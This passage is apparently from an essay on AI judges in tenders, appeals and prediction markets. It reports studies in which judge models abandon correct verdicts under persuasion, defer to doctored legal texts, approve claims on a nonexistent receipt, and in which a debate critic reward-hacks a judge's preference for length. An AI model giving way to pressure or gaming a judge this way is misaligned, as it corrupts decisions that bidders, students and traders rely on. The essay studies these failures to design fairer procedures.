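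The fit between the juror's politics and the defendant's background predicted the effect of a statement better than emotional appeal or remorse did. The experiment measured persuasion about guilt and blame, with no reply from the prosecution, so it provides little evidence about how jurors interpret a criterion. But it suggests that an operator who gives a judge a persona may also give it a bias toward one side that no advocate can fully overcome.

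An advocate can also appeal to authority by quoting a regulation or an earlier ruling. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models handle altered legal texts. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered from memory, then with the genuine documents, and then with versions that subtly changed dates, scope or the relationship between the laws. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading text.

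Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory, 97.5% with the genuine documents and 14.0% with the altered ones. GPT-OSS 120B scored 62.6%, 92.5% and 13.4% in the same three conditions. Both scores with altered documents are below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the altered documents were leading the models to particular wrong answers.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are especially deferential in law and that larger models defer more, but their figures are less clear. Four of the seven models did even worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones, and the larger of the two small Qwen models resisted slightly better than the smaller. It is also reasonable for a model to trust what looks like the official text when it has no other copy. Even so, the judge should receive laws, rulings and published clarifications from an official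 source, and an advocate should only be able to cite them. An opponent with access to the same source can then catch a misquotation.

### What theory promises

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) study when a decision-maker can rely on people who want a particular result and who can hide information but not fake it. They show that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows what each party wants may not need competition between the parties.

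To see why, suppose laboratories come in four equally common grades of independence, from 1 for full control by the bidder to 4 for no connection. A bidder can prove its laboratory's grade or stay silent. If the judge assumes that silent bidders have the average grade of 2.5, bidders with grades 3 and 4 will prove theirs. Only bidders with grades 1 and 2 then stay silent, so the judge lowers its assumption to 1.5, and bidders with grade 2 will prove theirs too. In the end only bidders with grade 1 stay silent, so the judge can tell every laboratory's grade.

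A naive judge that kept treating silence as 2.5 would never find out which bidders had grades 1 and 2. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition does not generally solve this problem, but can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival that knows the laboratory's grade and wants the bidder to lose will prove what the grade is, so even a naive judge will learn it.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask whether it is better to pay one neutral investigator or two advocates to look for evidence when pay can depend only on the decision. Suppose a search on either side has a 40% chance of finding a strong point, and strong points on both sides cancel out. A neutral investigator who earns 100 only if the evidence changes the status quo can expect 40 from searching one side and 48 from searching both, because there is a 48% chance that exactly one search succeeds. The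 second search adds only 8 because it may cancel out the first. An advocate who earns 100 only for a win, and whose opponent is also searching, gains an average of 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 24 by searching. Two advocates therefore need less pay than one neutral investigator to search both sides properly.

Later work is also fairly favourable to competition. Gentzkow and Kamenica find that having more competing parties tends to increase the information revealed, in a model where each party chooses what experiments to run on an unknown state of the world. But Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz point out that an adversarial trial first gathers information and then decides what to do with it, and that much of the economic literature comparing trial systems focuses on the first stage. A dispute about how to read a criterion belongs mostly to the second stage.

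### When there is no fact to reveal

In the tender, everyone knows who owns the laboratory. Anyone can find both readings of "independent" in a dictionary, so neither side can win by revealing a hidden one. The judge also can't infer anything from silence, because no bidder is withholding proof that the narrow reading is correct. No such proof exists if the tender's drafters never considered subsidiaries.

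The argument about search effort is also much weaker here. Dewatripont and Tirole explain how to motivate people when evidence is hard to find. A language model can easily write a hundred arguments for either reading, but judges that can tell which ones are good are scarce.

The assumption that bidders have opposed interests can also fail. If both leading bidders use laboratories that they own, both will argue for the wide reading, and a judge that hears every bidder will still hear only one side. That reading may harm the people who later use the product, and they are not at the hearing.

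Theory still helps with the parts of the dispute that the judge can check. The authority may have answered the same question in an earlier tender, a draft of the criteria may define the word, or another criterion may make no sense under one of the readings. An opponent has an incentive to find such evidence. Once both sides have presented it, any remaining disagreement is about which reading is better, and competition alone won't settle that.

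### What experiments with AI debate add

AI debate is a proposal from 2018 for supervising models that know more than their judges. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

In experiments published in 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, but it was less useful when the judge had the same information. A dispute over the wording of a criterion is closer to the second situation.

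In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic improved judging over hearing the solver alone in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that balances both kinds of error. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge tended to take the criticism on trust and checked less than it did without a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

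*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people gained more from debate than many AI judges did. The debates were about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after they questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, whether they voted or deliberated.

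Rhetorical style can also sway human judges, even when they hear both sides. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical style such as unnecessary jargon or extra length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge in a preliminary test, so a typical debate might show a smaller effect.

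These studies all used questions with right answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* is closer to a dispute over how to read a criterion, because its 145 questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. When the debaters spoke in turn, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second. Models were also more persuasive when they defended the position they already favoured. The experiment revealed these biases, but without right answers it could not show whether debate led to better decisions. A test on the meaning of "independent" would have the same problem unless the people who wrote the criterion had recorded what they meant.

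### How to run the hearing

The evidence is good enough to base the design of a hearing on, though nobody has tested the whole design. The authority has four choices to make for the tender.

The authority can let each bidder bring its own advocate or provide equal advocates itself. Providing them is fairer, because the choice of advocate alone shifted some judges' verdicts a lot. Each bidder would submit its points and any supporting documents, and the authority's models would write the arguments. Both advocates should see everyone's points, because the better-informed copies did better in the legal experiment. If no bidder supports the narrow reading, the authority would still assign an advocate to argue for it.

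If one model argues both sides, it may argue better for the reading it already prefers. The authority can instead have model A defend the narrow reading against model B, and then have them switch sides.

The judge should also hear every pair of arguments in both orders. Choosing the order at random would be fair, but the result would still depend on chance. With two assignments of sides and two orders, there are four hearings. If all four favour the same reading, the authority has a stable recommendation. If they don't, the official responsible for interpreting the criteria should see the disagreement and decide. Agreement does not prove that the reading is correct, because a judge that consistently prefers textual arguments could favour the same reading all four times.

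A length limit keeps either side from winning by writing more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) found that without one, a critic in training wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but the researchers acknowledge that the limits also kept the critic from explaining some points clearly. A tender probably needs a higher limit, because an argument about a definition may have to address earlier rulings and difficult examples. The 300 words allowed in the legal experiment are a reasonable starting point, with official documents attached separately. Since rebuttals added nothing in the coding and logic tests, one statement per side may be enough.

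The judge should not see the bids, for the same reason that the authority decides how to read the criteria before the bids arrive. The judge only has to decide whether "independent" requires separate ownership. Suttle and Lillis gave their judges the facts of each case and asked who should win, so their results don't show how much hiding the parties would help.

The advocates should be allowed to use invented cases, because an abstract question can be harder to answer well than a concrete one. Examples include a subsidiary with its own director, or an outside laboratory that depends on one client for all its income. Such cases show what each reading would lead to without revealing who benefits. The judge should give a definition, with reasons that respond to both arguments, rather than name a winner. Once the official approves the definition, the authority adds it to the locked rubric and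 applies it to every bid, including those from bidders who took no part in the hearing.

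## Handling challenges after a verdict

The judge has applied the locked reading, and the bidder with the subsidiary laboratory has lost its 20 points and the contract. The bidder can still appeal, and because it has seen the verdict and the reasons for it, it can aim its argument at the weakest reason. Often nobody has an incentive to argue the other side.

Some appeals are justified. The judge may have overlooked the ownership register or interpreted a criterion differently from the rubric. Refusing every appeal would leave such mistakes in place, but hearing appeals improves accuracy only if the judge, when challenged, corrects more mistakes than it makes.

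### Nine judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges*, a paper from Meta, gave nine AI judges 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's answer was safe, whether a machine had written a text, or whether an answer about politics hedged. Half of the tasks called for a yes-or-no verdict, and the other half used the same questions with a scale from 1 to 5. The paper then challenged each first verdict in six ways, in separate conversations of up to ten turns. The table shows the share of verdicts that flipped. On the five-point scale, a flip means a move of at least two places, or from the midpoint to either end.

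| Challenge | Yes-or-no, one turn | Five-point, one turn | Yes-or-no, ten turns | Five-point, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 0.5% | 26.7% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| An expert's opinion | 21.5% | 6.2% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Claimed agreement of three reviewers | 32.3% | 22.0% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| Rotation of the above | 21.7% | 8.5% | 37.1% | 23.7% |
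| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 10.2% | 54.5% | 44.5% |

The adaptive persuader, a model that tailored each argument to the conversation, flipped more verdicts with every turn, but repeating a scripted challenge achieved little after the first few turns. Allowing one written appeal instead of a conversation therefore removes much of a persistent advocate's advantage.

The researchers' headline figures are higher, at 25–71% under scripted challenges and 62–91% against the adaptive persuader. These ranges show how averages vary across tasks, not differences between models. In the second range, a verdict counted as flipped if any one of three persuaders succeeded.

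For comparison, the researchers also made changes that carried no information, such as repeating the prompt, adding a random string or swapping the order of two arguments. These changed 2–9% of each judge's verdicts, so ordinary instability explains only a small part of the stronger challenges' effect. Steadiness under meaningless changes also didn't predict resistance to argument. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest judge, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it flipped 44% under sustained pressure, the fourth-highest rate of the nine judges.

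The researchers chose items on which they expected judges to be uncertain, which inflates some of these rates. They checked this on only one safety task, which they repeated with 100 unselected items. The scripted challenges flipped 12.4% to 19.6% of verdicts on those items, between 5.3 and 12.7 percentage points fewer than on the selected ones. The adaptive persuader succeeded on 70.3% of the unselected items and 69.7% of the selected ones.

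These figures count flipped verdicts, so they measure persuasion in general and do not show whether the judges changed how they read the criteria.

### Corrections and new mistakes

Five of the six datasets have labels for the right verdict, so corrective flips (wrong to right) can be separated from corrupting ones (right to wrong). Under the scripted challenges, 56–63% of flips were corrupting, compared with 70% against the adaptive persuader. Flips were significantly more often corrective than corrupting in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of challenge.

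On a yes-or-no scale, the effect on accuracy follows directly:

change in accuracy = share of verdicts that flip × (corrective share − corrupting share)

If 30% of verdicts flip and 60% of the flips are corrupting, accuracy falls by 6 percentage points. If 50% of verdicts flip and 70% of the flips are corrupting, it falls by 20 points.

The Meta researchers conclude that the judges' tendency to agree with a challenger overpowers accurate reassessment, but the shares of corrupting flips alone don't establish that. If a judge was right 80% of the time and then flipped verdicts at random, 80% of its flips would be corrupting, because most of the verdicts it could flip were right. Testing whether a judge can recognise a justified challenge requires knowing what fraction of its right verdicts it abandons and what fraction of its wrong ones.

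### The scale affects the direction

Flips on yes-or-no scales were more often towards the restrictive verdict, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", while flips on five-point scales were more often towards the permissive one. In a dataset of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, 61% of yes-or-no flips were restrictive, compared with 22% of five-point flips.

The experiment did not establish the cause, but the researchers' best guess is that a judge can drift towards leniency one point at a time on a longer scale, while on a yes-or-no scale it has to reverse its verdict completely. The first verdicts may also matter. Every challenge opposed the first verdict, so a judge that had called most answers safe could flip mostly towards "unsafe".

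The five-point scales in the table resisted the first challenge much better, partly because of how the study defines a flip. If each point on the scale is worth marks, a student who talks the judge from 3 to 4 gains marks, but the study doesn't count this as a flip. An operator therefore has less reason to prefer five-point scales than the table might suggest.

### Reversals without steering

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) separates two effects of an appeal that a flip rate combines. An appeal can make a judge abandon its verdict, and it can move the judge towards the side the appeal favours.

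Researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Asking the same question again changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and asking the judges to reconsider without arguing for either side changed none. When the researchers argued for the losing answer, the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% when the challenge cited outside experts.

In a second experiment, Dutta and Moharir assigned the answer that a challenge would favour independently of the first verdict. They used three scores:

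susceptibility = P(verdict after challenge ≠ first verdict)

steering = P(verdict after challenge = favoured answer) − P(verdict after neutral reconsideration = favoured answer)

robustness = 1 − ½ × susceptibility − ½ × steering

The last formula counts negative steering as zero. Susceptibility was 0.194 and steering was −0.018, so robustness was 1 − 0.097 = 0.903. In the first experiment, robustness was 0.51.

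Much of this difference comes from the design. When there are only two answers and the challenge always favours the losing one, every reversal is also a move towards the favoured answer. Steering and susceptibility are therefore equal, at 0.49 each, and the robustness score subtracts the same reversals twice.

When the researchers assigned targets independently, about half of the challenges supported the verdict that the judge had already given. Let f be the flip rate when a challenge opposes the first verdict and g the rate when it supports it. With an even split, and if neutral reconsideration changes nothing,

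susceptibility = (f + g) / 2 and steering = (f − g) / 2

which gives f = 0.176 and g = 0.212. The judges left their first choice about as often when the challenge agreed with it as when it disagreed. These movements cancelled out, so there was no net steering.

The judge seems to treat any challenge as a sign of error rather than weigh the arguments. But the change of design cannot explain everything, because opposing challenges flipped 49% of verdicts in the first experiment and apparently only about 18% in the second. The wording or the particular cases probably mattered too.

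The first design is closer to a real appeal, since people rarely appeal verdicts they like. The second better tests whether the judge follows the argument. An operator needs both, because a judge can show no net steering when challenges come from all sides and still concede a lot when only losers challenge.

Dutta and Moharir also report the two rates missing from *Jagged Judges*. In the first experiment, the judges gave up 45% of the verdicts that matched human preferences and 54% of those that did not, so they were slightly better than chance at recognising their own mistakes. But 68% of the first verdicts were right, so 31% of all verdicts (0.68 × 45%) flipped from right to wrong and 17% (0.32 × 54%) flipped from wrong to right. This is why 64% of the flips were corrupting.

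Neither confidence nor explanations helped identify the fragile verdicts. The judges always rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100. After a reversal, the new explanation shared little wording with the old one, which suggests that the judges were justifying a new verdict instead of finding an error in their previous reasoning. Both models date from 2024, so the flip rates are poor estimates for current judges, but the distinction between susceptibility and steering still applies.

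### The same argument in a new conversation

A judge may resist an argument better when the argument isn't part of an ongoing conversation. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then paired each answer with a conflicting answer and its reasoning from another model. The model received the conflicting answer as a user's reply in one condition and compared both answers in a single prompt in the other.

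On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56% of the time when it came as a reply and 44% when they compared the two answers side by side. Seven of the eight models showed this difference, though it was not always significant, and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite. Side-by-side comparison reduced how often models abandoned right answers, from 45% to 31%, but also how often they accepted a correction, from 66% to 56%.

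The wording of a reply could matter more than its reasons. When the reply merely asserted the other answer in casual language, the models adopted that answer 84.5% of the time. An appeal process that lets a party write directly to the judge can therefore reward the party for being assertive rather than for giving good reasons.

Kim and Khashabi recommend opening a new session and asking the model to compare the conflicting answers side by side, rather than replying to its verdict. Both methods improved accuracy in their experiment, but that result depends on the sample, in which only about half of the first answers were right. If a judge started at 80% accuracy and somebody challenged every verdict, the same average flip rates would lower accuracy to 57% with replies and 66% with side-by-side comparison.

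Models differ widely in how often they abandon a correct answer when challenged. In *Who Flips?*, a study from the ICML machine learning conference, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions from 57 subjects. When a model answered correctly, it then read an argument for a wrong option, without social pressure, so every flip turned a right answer into a wrong one. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3%. Differences between the models receiving the arguments explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, while differences between the models writing them explained 12%.

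Flips were most common in subjects that depend on interpretation. They averaged 81% for moral disputes and 75% for professional law, but 21% for elementary mathematics. This suggests that disputes over interpretation are more vulnerable than disputes over calculation, though all of these questions had an official answer. Choosing the most effective argument from all the models' attempts raised flip rates by up to 23.6 points, so an interested party that can test many drafts on other models may have an advantage over one that sends its first.

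Nikeghbal and colleagues did not challenge any wrong answers, so a model with a low flip rate in their study may be good at rejecting bad arguments, or it may reject all arguments. The difference is essential for an appeal judge, which must also accept good arguments.

### Claims of new evidence

Requiring new evidence may not keep out appeals that only repeat an argument, because an unsupported claim of new evidence can persuade the judge.

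Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, built 130 requests, including insurance claims and university applications, that clearly failed the written criteria because the verified record lacked one required item. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 denied a claim for a broken kitchen mixer because the customer had no proof of ownership. The customer replied that a receipt was attached. There was none, but the judge approved the claim. It denied the claim when the same message came with a fresh copy of the request.

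Across seven combinations of model and reasoning mode, judges approved the unverified claim 14 to 49 percentage points more often after a denial than on a fresh request. The effect was at least as large when the reviewer had only promised to consider further information, so the denial was not the cause. Judges may be responding to later messages because they look more up to date than the record. Adding a line saying that someone had rechecked the record and found no change removed most of the advantage of a separate message for three of the four model families.

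Arguments that added no facts barely worked. Including them in the original request raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points, and polite persistence or emotional appeals after a denial succeeded in no more than 1.9% of cases. The contrast with *Jagged Judges* is encouraging for locked rubrics, because these criteria were explicit and the requests plainly failed them. It provides little evidence about disputes over what a criterion means.

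GPT-6.1-sol approved none of the requests in any condition. However, it had helped select them by confirming that each deserved a denial, and the researchers ran it only once per case. The result is still a good sign that stronger models can keep a party's claims separate from verified facts when the criteria are clear.

For the other models, the researchers added an instruction to treat everything the customer wrote as unverified. This cut approvals after a denial to 5.2% or less in three model families, but approvals reached 45.3% for one judge after the earlier promise to consider more information. The instruction also made Haiku reject some requests even though the record confirmed the missing item. Checking evidence before the judge sees it avoids having to choose between wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

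### 185 appeals in a programming course

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes an appeal system used at Gebze Technical University in Turkey. Language models graded about 850 papers in an object-oriented programming course. Students submitted 185 appeals through a form, and language models also reviewed these, with access to the question, rubric, answer, first evaluation and student's objection.

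Appeals changed the grade in 137 cases, or 74%. The average grade across all appealed papers rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100. Grades on quizzes, which usually had a single question, rose by 14.8 points on average, compared with 5.7 for the midterm and 7.5 for the final exam. Some students complained that they had received no credit for partly correct work. Such complaints can be disputes over how to read the rubric, but the researchers do not separate them from appeals about overlooked facts.

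The figures show that appeals had large consequences. They don't show how many of the first grades were wrong, because nobody checked the new grades against an independent standard. The researchers also didn't regrade a comparable group of papers without an appeal, so the effect of the students' arguments is unknown. The appealed papers started with low grades, and if some were low by bad luck, a second grading would raise the average even if no student had made an argument.

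Regrading alone can change many grades. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), researchers regraded 40 exams that students had taken as conversations with an AI system. Only 35% of the new grades matched the originals exactly, though 80% were within one grade level. The original model's grades also changed under the new grading procedure, so the choice of model was not the main cause. Combining the marks consistently removed about half of the disagreement.

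A better trial of the Turkish system would have taken a random sample of papers and regraded each one with and without the student's objection. Teachers who did not know which version they were reading could then have decided which grades were right.

### When only the losers appeal

Suppose an AI judge has given 500 passes and 500 fails, and 100 of each are wrong, so 80% of its verdicts are right. All 500 who failed then appeal, and nobody else does. The judge reverses 60% of the wrong fails and 30% of the right ones.

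| | Before appeals | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Right passes | 400 | 460 |
| Wrong passes | 100 | 220 |
| Right fails | 400 | 280 |
| Wrong fails | 100 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Pass rate | 50% | 68% |

The judge corrects 60 mistakes and makes 120 new ones. It is twice as likely to grant a justified appeal as an unjustified one, but there are four times as many correct fails as incorrect ones. The share of passes that are undeserved rises from a fifth to almost a third.

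If the judge overturns only 15% of the 400 correct fails, appeals add 60 errors, as many as they fix. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the pass rate rises to 62%, even though only 50% of the submissions deserve to pass. Most of the errors are now wrong passes, which favour the submitters.

More generally, let a be the share of appealed verdicts that are right, r the flip rate for right verdicts and w the flip rate for wrong ones. Appeals improve accuracy if w(1 − a) > ra, which means

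a < w / (w + r)

| Source of the flip rates | Right verdicts flipped | Wrong verdicts flipped | Appeals help if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30% | 60% | 67% |
| Dutta and Moharir, opposing challenge | 45% | 54% | 55% |
| Kim and Khashabi, reply | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| Kim and Khashabi, side by side | 31% | 56% | 64% |

At any of these flip rates, appeals would lower the accuracy of a judge that is right 80% of the time. The rates come from older models and other tasks, so an operator should measure its own judge's rates by appealing verdicts it already knows to be right or wrong. The formula also means that a more accurate judge needs a stricter appeal process, because fewer of the appeals it receives will be justified.

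The calculation assumes that everyone who fails will appeal. If all 100 people who were wrongly failed appeal, but only 100 of the 400 who were correctly failed do, the same judge corrects 60 mistakes and makes 30 new ones, and accuracy rises to 83%. Deterring unjustified appeals can therefore help as much as improving the judge. An appeal fee might deter them, but it would also stop people who have a good case and little money, and a rich company would hardly notice it.

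### Disagreement among judges as a warning

An authority can look for fragile verdicts before anyone appeals. The Meta researchers compared three warning signs, and the best was a small majority among the nine judges' first verdicts. The smaller the majority, the more often judges later flipped on that item. The rank correlation between majority size and flipping averaged −0.59 and was negative in all 84 combinations of task and challenge, though close to zero in one. For the other two signs, the correlation with flipping averaged 0.42 in magnitude for instability when the same judge repeated the prompt and 0.37 for sensitivity to the order of the arguments.

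Dutta and Moharir found the same pattern with only two judges. Opposing challenges flipped 75% of verdicts where the judges had initially disagreed and 43% where they had agreed, although the first group had only 17 pairs. Disagreement among humans also somewhat predicts which verdicts will flip. On one of the Meta researchers' safety tasks, a claimed consensus flipped 37% of the yes-or-no verdicts on items that had divided human annotators and 27% on items where the annotators were unanimous.

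A split panel is a good reason to have a person review the verdict before the authority publishes it. Otherwise, the outcome may depend on which party happens to appeal. Agreement among the judges offers only limited reassurance. The flip rate of 43% shows that judges can agree and still be easy to sway, and on the Thai bar exam most models agreed on a reading that one of the three examiners rejected. A panel also costs more than a single judge, and the Meta researchers did not test panels smaller than nine.

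### An appeal procedure

The judge deciding an appeal should start a new conversation with the locked rubric, the original bid and any verified corrections. It should not see the first verdict, the reasons for it or the appeal letter. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, Haiku without reasoning approved 44% of unverified claims made in reply to a denial, but 11% of those made as written appeals in a new conversation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning still approved 41% of the written appeals, so a new conversation is not enough if the judge reads unverified claims.

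The authority should ask whether the bid meets the criterion, not whether the bidder or the first judge is correct. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, found that asking about the speaker instead of the statement made some models too agreeable and others too critical. The fresh judge must also use the same grading procedure as the first, or the appeal will change marks for reasons unrelated to the bidder's case.

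Each party should get only one appeal on the same facts. If a new judge wrongly passes a failing bid 10% of the time, and the appeals are independent, a bidder that can appeal three times has a 27% chance of success without improving its case.

An appeal should qualify only if it identifies a fact missing from the record or a specific place where the verdict departs from the locked reading. Officials check any new document at its source and add it to the record before the fresh judge starts. For example, if an appeal claims that the bidder sold its laboratory before the tests, they would check the ownership register. The authority can also run the fresh judge on the unchanged record. If the verdict changes there too, the new fact did not cause the change, and a person should examine the case.

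Some bidders will accept the facts and the locked wording but argue that "independent" should mean something else. The official who interprets the criteria decides that argument, and still should not know which bidder it would help. If the locked reading already covers the case, the appeal fails. If it leaves a gap, the official rules on the meaning and the authority rejudges every bid the ruling could affect, including those from companies that did not appeal. The bidder then has less to gain from a convenient reading, since a rival with its own laboratory may receive the same 20 points.

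Appeals will not reveal wrong passes, so the authority needs to check a random sample of passes. The same persuadable judge should not do this check. In the example, if someone challenged every pass as well as every fail, and the judge reversed correct and incorrect passes at the same rates as correct and incorrect fails, the pass rate would return to 50% but accuracy would drop to 68%. People who know the subject should review the sample instead, without hearing an argument for either side. If they check 100 of the original 500 passes, they can expect to find about 20 errors and estimate the error rate to within roughly 8 percentage points. Losing bidders in a tender may find some wrong passes, because each has a reason to challenge the winner, but hardly any student will report an exam mark that is too high.

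## Worked case: disputed prediction-market questions

An appeal over a tender involves only a few companies, but in a prediction market anyone can bet on how a question's criteria will be interpreted, sometimes even after the event is over.

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 35 cents implies that traders put the chance at roughly 35%. Someone then has to resolve the question by deciding whether the event happened. In *Antitrust Principles for Prediction Markets*, Miller calls this an adjudicative step because it turns events into a settled fact that determines who gets paid. The question's rules are the grading criterion, and everyone who holds a contract has a financial stake in the decision.

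### How Kalshi and Polymarket decide

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, resolves its own markets. Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that Kalshi's staff check the outcome against sources named in advance, such as official statistics, and that a committee handles ambiguous cases. Traders can complain but can't vote on the outcome.

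Polymarket leaves disputes to UMA, a separate blockchain system. The process has four steps.

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit.
2. Other people have between two hours and two days to challenge it. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. After a challenge, someone proposes an outcome again. A second challenge sends the question to a vote, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May Bitcoin sale*.
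4. People who own UMA's token vote over two to four days. Votes count in proportion to tokens, and voters on the losing side pay a penalty.

Most questions never get that far. Kota reports that people challenge about 1.5% of proposals.

The penalty gives voters a reason to side with the majority, although it is meant to make them honest. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compares this to a beauty contest in which each judge tries to guess the other judges' favourite. Voters can expect each other to choose the truth when the facts are plain, but when a criterion has two plausible readings, the safest vote is for the one that looks more popular. Bettors therefore have a reason to make the reading that favours their bets look popular.

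### Voters with money on the result

Bettors can argue for a reading on Discord, a chat service where UMA voters discuss disputes, and they can also vote. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake. Barron's (2026) took a random sample of 50 questions decided by vote and found that 36 included voters with active bets, all of whom chose the side they had bet on.

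This means the vote is not an independent check on the bettors. It doesn't prove bad faith, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is Yes will both bet and vote that way. The bettors may also have few people to persuade, since ten wallets control more than half of the votes in most disputes, according to ReadOn's *Strange Judges*.

One voter who regularly bet on the disputes he judged told the Journal's reporters, in effect, that people with nothing at stake don't bother to do the research. Dewatripont and Tirole argue similarly for paying advocates, though advocates don't normally vote on the outcome.

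Astral Codex Ten retells a trader's account of successful lobbying in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. UMA voters had already decided that an apparent agreement in February did not count. In March, holders of Yes contracts argued again that it did, while Polymarket's staff were away and few voters were paying attention. With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee recommended No. That was too late to change the result, so Polymarket switched its recommendation to Yes, and the vote ended 99% for Yes. The argument was about what counts as an agreement, but some voters may have followed the crowd without changing their interpretation of the question.

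### Did Cardi B "perform"?

On February 8, 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced with other celebrities in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, without a microphone. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether she sang along, while *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (Front Office Sports, 2026) describes her as "dancing and singing".

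Traders had wagered more than $47.3 million in Kalshi's market on who would perform, and a Polymarket contract had more than $10 million in volume. The Kalshi figure covers the whole market, so the amount wagered on Cardi B alone was smaller.

Polymarket's rules required only that she perform live and in person during the show. The footage was to be the main source, supplemented by credible reporting. The rules did not define "perform".

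Kalshi's definition of a performance was long and contradictory. The newsletter article *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show* reproduces the rules. To count, someone had to appear on stage or in the broadcast, perform (dancing was a listed example), and be either a scheduled performer or a guest in another artist's performance. But a later list of things that did not constitute a performance included "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments".

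The article also includes a Yes holder's argument for the wide reading, on which dancing is enough. He points out that the rules define the verb "performs" to include dancing. He thinks the later list defines only the noun "performance", which appears in the requirement about being a guest in another artist's performance. He concludes that Cardi B met every requirement, since Bad Bunny plainly gave a performance and she was his guest.

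This argument is clever, but it leaves the exclusion with almost nothing to exclude. The list of what counts as a performance also describes what the named performer does, such as singing or playing an instrument as a guest, which suggests that both lists are about Cardi B and not her host. The narrow reading has a similar problem. If dancing never counts without singing or playing, there was no reason to list it as an example. I find the narrow reading somewhat more convincing because the exclusion describes this exact situation, but the text supports either reading.

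The choice of reading also determines which facts matter. Whether Cardi B sang matters only on the narrow reading, because on the wide one she performed either way. The footage didn't settle whether she sang.

Kalshi suspended trading and used a rule that gives it discretion over ambiguities. It paid out at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. In its notice, Kalshi restated the narrow reading but still called the outcome ambiguous, presumably because nobody could be sure whether she had sung.

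Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes the payout as essentially a refund, but a refund would have depended on what each trader paid. At the settlement price, a trader who had bought Yes at 60 cents lost 34 cents, and one who had bought at 10 cents gained 16. Settling at the last price also gives traders an incentive to push it in their favour before the suspension. Trading continued for more than half an hour after the show, though there is no evidence that anyone manipulated the price.

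On Polymarket, someone disputed the proposed answer of Yes, but the market still resolved to Yes. A Yes contract therefore paid $1 there, compared with 26 cents on Kalshi. One Kalshi trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, and asked for $3,700. The law firm Steptoe notes that the agency distanced itself from the dispute, saying that the platforms write their own rulebooks.

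The two platforms had different criteria, so their judges were not interpreting the same words. The case still shows that a longer definition can be less clear than no definition. Testing the definition on a hypothetical guest who dances but doesn't sing would have exposed the contradiction before trading opened. Steptoe also recommends testing contracts against surprise appearances and partial participation.

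### Agreement with past rulings

An AI judge would have no bet on the result. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models would reach the same outcomes as UMA. Of the 558 disputed Polymarket questions in the study, 259 had a final outcome. Five models with web access answered each of those questions three times, and the majority answer counted.

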